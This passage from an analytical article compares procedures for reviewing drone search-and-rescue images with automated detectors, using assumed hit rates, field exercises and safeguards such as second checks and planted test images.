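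Rescuers in Piedmont, Italy, inspected drone images by eye until 2023, according to Trud's *Червен пиксел в снега* ("A red pixel in the snow"), a Bulgarian account of a BBC report. In July 2025 they searched for a climber who had disappeared near Monviso the previous September. Software scanned more than 2,600 photographs and, according to India TV's *How artificial intelligence helped locate a missing Italian climber* (2026), flagged dozens of anomalies. One was the climber's red helmet, which led rescuers to his body.

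These successes show that reviewing only the flagged frames can be enough to find a missing person. How often the person was in a frame that nobody opened is unknown, because a team that misses someone this way usually never finds out.

Murphy and Manzini would prefer software that ranks the images by how strong the signs of a victim are and highlights where to look. Some tools come close. Synthetaic's RAIC groups pieces of images by how closely they resemble an example the user supplies, according to *AI and Drones for Search and Rescue*. With a ranked list, the team can work downwards until it runs out of time, whereas reviewing only the flagged images amounts to stopping at frame 400.

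### Four procedures with assumed numbers

All the values in this comparison are assumptions. Everyone the team is looking for appears somewhere in the 8,000 frames, and the detector flags 80% of these people in at least one frame. Reviewers who see the marks find 90% of the flagged people. Without marks, they find 80% of the people the detector would flag and 50% of those it misses. With marks on the screen from the start, they find only 25% of the people the detector misses.

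The first section's formula then gives the totals.

| Procedure | Flagged people found | Unflagged people found | Total | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged-only | 0.8 × 90% = 72% | none | 72% | 1.1 |
| Every frame, unaided | 0.8 × 80% = 64% | 0.2 × 50% = 10% | 74% | 22.2 |
| Every frame, marks-first | 0.8 × 90% = 72% | 0.2 × 25% = 5% | 77% | 22.2 |
| Every frame, marks-after | 0.8 × 90% = 72% | 0.2 × 50% = 10% | 82% | 23.3 |

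In marks-after review, the extra 1.1 hours are for a second look at the 400 flagged frames.

Flagged-only review finds almost as many people as unaided review of every frame, in a twentieth of the time, but the two procedures miss different people. Of every 100 people, flagged-only review misses 28, and 20 of those are in frames that nobody opened. Unaided review misses 26, and the detector would have flagged 16 of them.

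The assumed fall from 50% to 25% in the share of unflagged people found is about as steep as the film readers' loss on unmarked cancers in 2004, and much steeper than the loss in the larger British trial. Nobody has measured this loss for drone images. Marks-first review would do no better than unaided review if reviewers with marks found 10% of the unflagged people, and would match marks-after review if they found 50%.

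### Changing the assumptions

The detector's sensitivity matters most, and a team is unlikely to know it. The next table varies the share of people that the detector flags. Unaided reviewers don't use the detector, so their total stays at 74%. The table assumes that marks-first reviewers don't notice when the detector is better or worse than usual, so they still find half of the unflagged people they would have found unaided.

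| Share of people flagged | Flagged-only | Unaided | Marks-first | Marks-after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| 80% | 72% | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| 50% | 45% | 74% | 62% | 79% |
| 20% | 18% | 74% | 47% | 76% |

Flagged-only review beats unaided review when the detector flags more than about 82% of people, and marks-first review does so above 74%. With a poor detector, both do much worse than unaided review. A poor detector barely affects marks-after review, because reviewers have already searched the images before they see the marks.

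That advantage comes partly from the assumptions. If drone reviewers find five points fewer of the flagged people when marks appear late, as Kunar's volunteers did with cued cancers, marks-after review finds 78% overall instead of 82%. If they also search less carefully because they expect marks, and find 45% of the unflagged people instead of 50%, the total is 77%, the same as marks-first review.

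The review times are uncertain too. Ten seconds per image is quick, since Murphy and Manzini put the usual inspection time at one to three minutes. At that pace, 8,000 images take 133 to 400 hours and the 400 flagged frames take 7 to 20. The detector may also flag more than 400. It would flag about 590 images at the rate of the better-trained neural network in the Wu-Murad search. At the colour-based detector's rate, it would flag about 2,230, which would take six hours to review at 10 seconds each.

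False marks waste more effort when a reviewer can't dismiss them on the screen. Murphy and Manzini point out that after a flood, ground teams have to cross debris and mud to check each candidate location.

### A field exercise with hidden clothing

Weldon and Hupy (2020), in *Investigating Methods for Integrating Unmanned Aerial Systems in Search and Rescue Operations*, compared unaided review with something close to flagged-only review. Their drone took 1,075 photographs over a Purdue University forest in Indiana, where a third party had hidden articles of clothing and a dressed mannequin. The researchers excluded one article because even the person who had hidden it couldn't find it, which left six objects.

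Four students used Loc8, commercial software that flags pixels of a chosen colour, and inspected what it flagged. Ten others opened the photographs in an ordinary image viewer. The ten found five objects in under 30 minutes, and the four with Loc8 found three in just over 36 minutes.

Weldon and Hupy call the result mixed, because the software group spent fewer person-hours per object. But that group had also spent 38 minutes defining the colours to search for. Including that time, its four students used about 4.9 person-hours to find three objects, while the ten used at most five person-hours to find five objects.

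The software group missed the mannequin because shadow had changed the colour of its clothes. They also missed both black objects. When one student searched for the darkest shade, Loc8 marked tens of thousands of pixels in several images. The software drops such images from its results because so many marks are probably false. An image can therefore go unflagged because the software marked too many pixels in it, not only because it marked too few.

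Six objects are too few to estimate hit rates, and the groups differed in size and experience. One unusually sharp-eyed student may also explain part of the unaided group's success, since others in that group couldn't see the mannequin even when someone pointed it out.

The unaided group's advantage didn't last. They searched for two hours in total without finding the sixth object, and were tired and bored after the first hour. Ten of their 14 false reports came after their last find. Real searches involve many more images, and reviewers can't be sure that the person is in any of them.

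### When time is short

In the worked search, opening the flagged frames takes 1.1 hours and adds 72 percentage points to the chance of finding the person, or about 65 points an hour. Opening every frame unaided, in the order the drone took them, adds 3.3 points an hour. After three hours, a reviewer would have a 10% chance of having found the person by unaided review, compared with 73% by opening the flagged frames first and then starting on the others. Unaided review takes more than 21 hours to match the chance from opening only the flagged frames.

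Delay also reduces the chance of finding someone alive. Niedzielski and colleagues cite a Virginia study of missing people with Alzheimer's disease, in which 46% of those missing for more than 24 hours were dead when found, as were 62% of those missing for more than 48 hours. A team with one reviewer may therefore do better to fly and check the next area than to spend 21 hours on the unflagged frames of this one. With ten reviewers, the same frames take about two hours, so checking them is easier to justify.

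Each hour on the 7,600 unflagged frames adds about half a percentage point if reviewers find half of the people there, and a quarter of a point if they find a quarter. It is better to use the second hour on the 400 flagged frames. The first reviewer missed 28 of every 100 people, and 8 of those 28 are in the flagged frames. If a second reviewer found a third of those eight, the total would rise by 2.7 points in 67 minutes, about five times the rate for unflagged frames. The second look finds more people per hour unless the second reviewer finds fewer than 7% of the eight.

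After that, a team can get more from each hour spent on the unflagged frames by choosing which to open first. If half of the unflagged people were in a quarter of the frames, such as those with gaps in the tree canopy, opening that quarter first would add nearly a point an hour. Weldon and Hupy's unaided group did something similar. It assigned people to examine canopy gaps and follow tracks, and found two of its five objects that way, including the mannequin.

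### A person in three frames

Neighbouring drone images overlap, so a person usually appears in several. Civil Air Patrol, the US Air Force's volunteer auxiliary, advises its drone crews to use 50% overlap by default and at least 75% over dense foliage. In Arizona desert with moderate vegetation, flights with 30–50% overlap usually give two or three images of each practice target that reviewers find. MRMap's flights photograph each point six to nine times.

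Published tests usually measure how often a detector finds a person in a single photograph. Suppose this rate is 80% and the missing person appears in three frames. If the misses are independent, the detector misses all three 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time, so it flags the person in at least one frame about 99% of the time. But if the misses have one cause that affects all three frames, such as darkness, muddy clothing or an unusual posture, the detector flags the person 80% of the time, the same as with one frame.

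Real searches probably fall between these cases. If the detector could never recognise 10% of the people, and missed the others only by chance, capturing each person in three frames would raise its sensitivity from 80% to about 90%. More overlap would add almost nothing, because the people still unflagged would be the ones it can't recognise.

Weldon and Hupy's mannequin illustrates a shared cause. With 80% overlap in both directions, the drone should have photographed each point about 25 times, but the canopy hid the mannequin in all but two images. Shadow had altered its colours in those two, and the software missed it in both.

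SARUAV's test results are more encouraging. Niedzielski and colleagues report that in ten test flights the software detected 67 of 70 people in at least one photograph. In the Polish rescue, it detected the missing man in all three photographs that showed him. But several of these researchers work for the company that sells the software, and the test flights were mostly over open ground or leafless trees. The results also don't show whether the software missed people at random or missed the same people in every frame.

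A team could get some idea of whether extra overlap helps by checking how often the detector marks the team's own searchers in its images. If the detector marks a searcher in some frames and not in others, extra overlap probably helps. If it marks some searchers every time and others never, its misses probably have shared causes.

Overlap can also save reviewers time. If every spot on the ground appears in three frames, a reviewer could see all of it once by opening about a third of the unflagged frames, which would take seven hours instead of 21. If reviewers miss a person for the same reason in every frame, they lose nothing by skipping the rest. If their misses are independent, those seven hours add about 4 points instead of 10, which is still slightly more per hour than opening every frame.

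### Areas recorded as searched

Search managers decide where to send people next partly by crossing off areas. DroneDJ describes marking areas as "clear" so that teams don't search them again. Some software logs searches automatically. According to GeoConnexion's *DJI and DroneSAR bring search and rescue app to first responders*, DroneSAR records completed search patterns so that one crew can hand over to the next. A completed flight pattern shows where the camera went but not whether anyone looked at the pictures.

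Suppose searchers think there is a 50% chance that the person is in a certain area. They fly over it, open only the flagged frames and find nobody. With the 72% sensitivity assumed above, there was a 14% chance that the person was there and the review missed them, and a 50% chance that the person was somewhere else. The chance that the person is in the area is now 14 / (14 + 50), or 22%, which may still be higher than for areas nobody has searched.

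In poor light, the detector may flag only 20% of people. Flagged-only review then finds 18%, and if it finds no one, the chance that the person is in the area falls only from 50% to 45%. A manager who sees "searched" on the map and sends the teams elsewhere would be abandoning the most likely place. Flying the area again with the same detector may miss the person again, because whatever hid them the first time may still hide them. Marks-after review of every frame finds 76% of people with such a detector under the same assumptions, but if it finds no one, there is still a 19% chance that the person is there.

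The Polish rescue had a version of this problem, although it ended well. The software started processing the photographs of the missing man's location just before two in the afternoon and finished in less than two minutes. The analyst then paused the checking until after six in the evening, so the software's mark on the man went unchecked for about four hours before the analyst confirmed it.

Niedzielski and colleagues also found that two drone flights overlapped, while a considerable strip between other flights went unphotographed. The software never processed the 128 photographs taken on the first flight, at about four in the morning. A map showing only that drones had flown would not have revealed these problems.

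### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The first safeguard is to start with the flagged frames, have a second person check them, and then work through the rest in order of priority until time runs out. The arithmetic above supports this order. The Tsinghua experiment and the Purdue exercise give some reason not to stop at the flagged frames, though both were small. Reviewers may still miss targets in the remaining frames because they know the detector found nothing there. In the Warwick experiments, volunteers missed more cancers when the software had not flagged the image, even though its flags didn't include boxes.

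A team can reduce that problem by giving the two jobs to different people. One or two people check the marks, and the rest search every frame, including the flagged ones, with the marks hidden, so they can't take a missing mark as a sign that a frame is empty. The searchers would still know that a detector was running, and eye tracking showed that people look at less of an image when they expect marks to appear later. Airport researchers recommend a similar separation, with every alarmed bag going to a second search.

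With the assumed rates, this arrangement takes about 23 person-hours and finds between 82% and 88% of people, depending on whether the two groups miss the same flagged people. Nobody has tested it on drone images, but it suits the volunteers who usually turn up, because they need little training to look at photographs, while Loc8's users wanted more practice even after 45 minutes of instruction.

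Planted test images, like the threat pictures that airports insert into 1–4% of bag images, can show whether reviewers are still finding people. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners' scores on the planted images predicted how well they did in covert tests with real prohibited items. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners.

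A search can't plant that many test images for each reviewer. Adding them to a team's 7,600 unflagged frames at a rate of 2% would take 152, or about 15 for each of ten reviewers. By the formula that Buser and colleagues used, the reliability would be only about 0.26, too low to compare individuals. But the 152 together would measure the whole team's hit rate to within about 8 points, which would directly estimate u, the share of unflagged people that reviewers find. They would add 25 minutes of viewing.

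The people in the test images have to resemble those the detector misses. At one airport, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. A drone team could avoid this by photographing a colleague lying under a tree in the search area, in the same light and from the same height as the search images. Running those photographs through the detector would also show whether it still works in that light. The team has to tell reviewers promptly which finds were planted, as airport systems do, so that nobody sends a ground team to look for the colleague.

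The last safeguard is a record of which frames a person opened. ADIAT's exports include a map of the images with areas of interest and a report that leaves out the ones the user has hidden. These list what the detector found and the user kept, so a later reader can't tell whether a person looked at the rest. A fuller record would list, for each area, the flights, the light, the detector's settings, and how many flagged and unflagged frames someone opened, with or without marks. In the Polish search, it would have shown the man's flight as processed but not yet checked. After flagged-only review of the 8,000 images, the entry would read "400 of 8,000 frames viewed".
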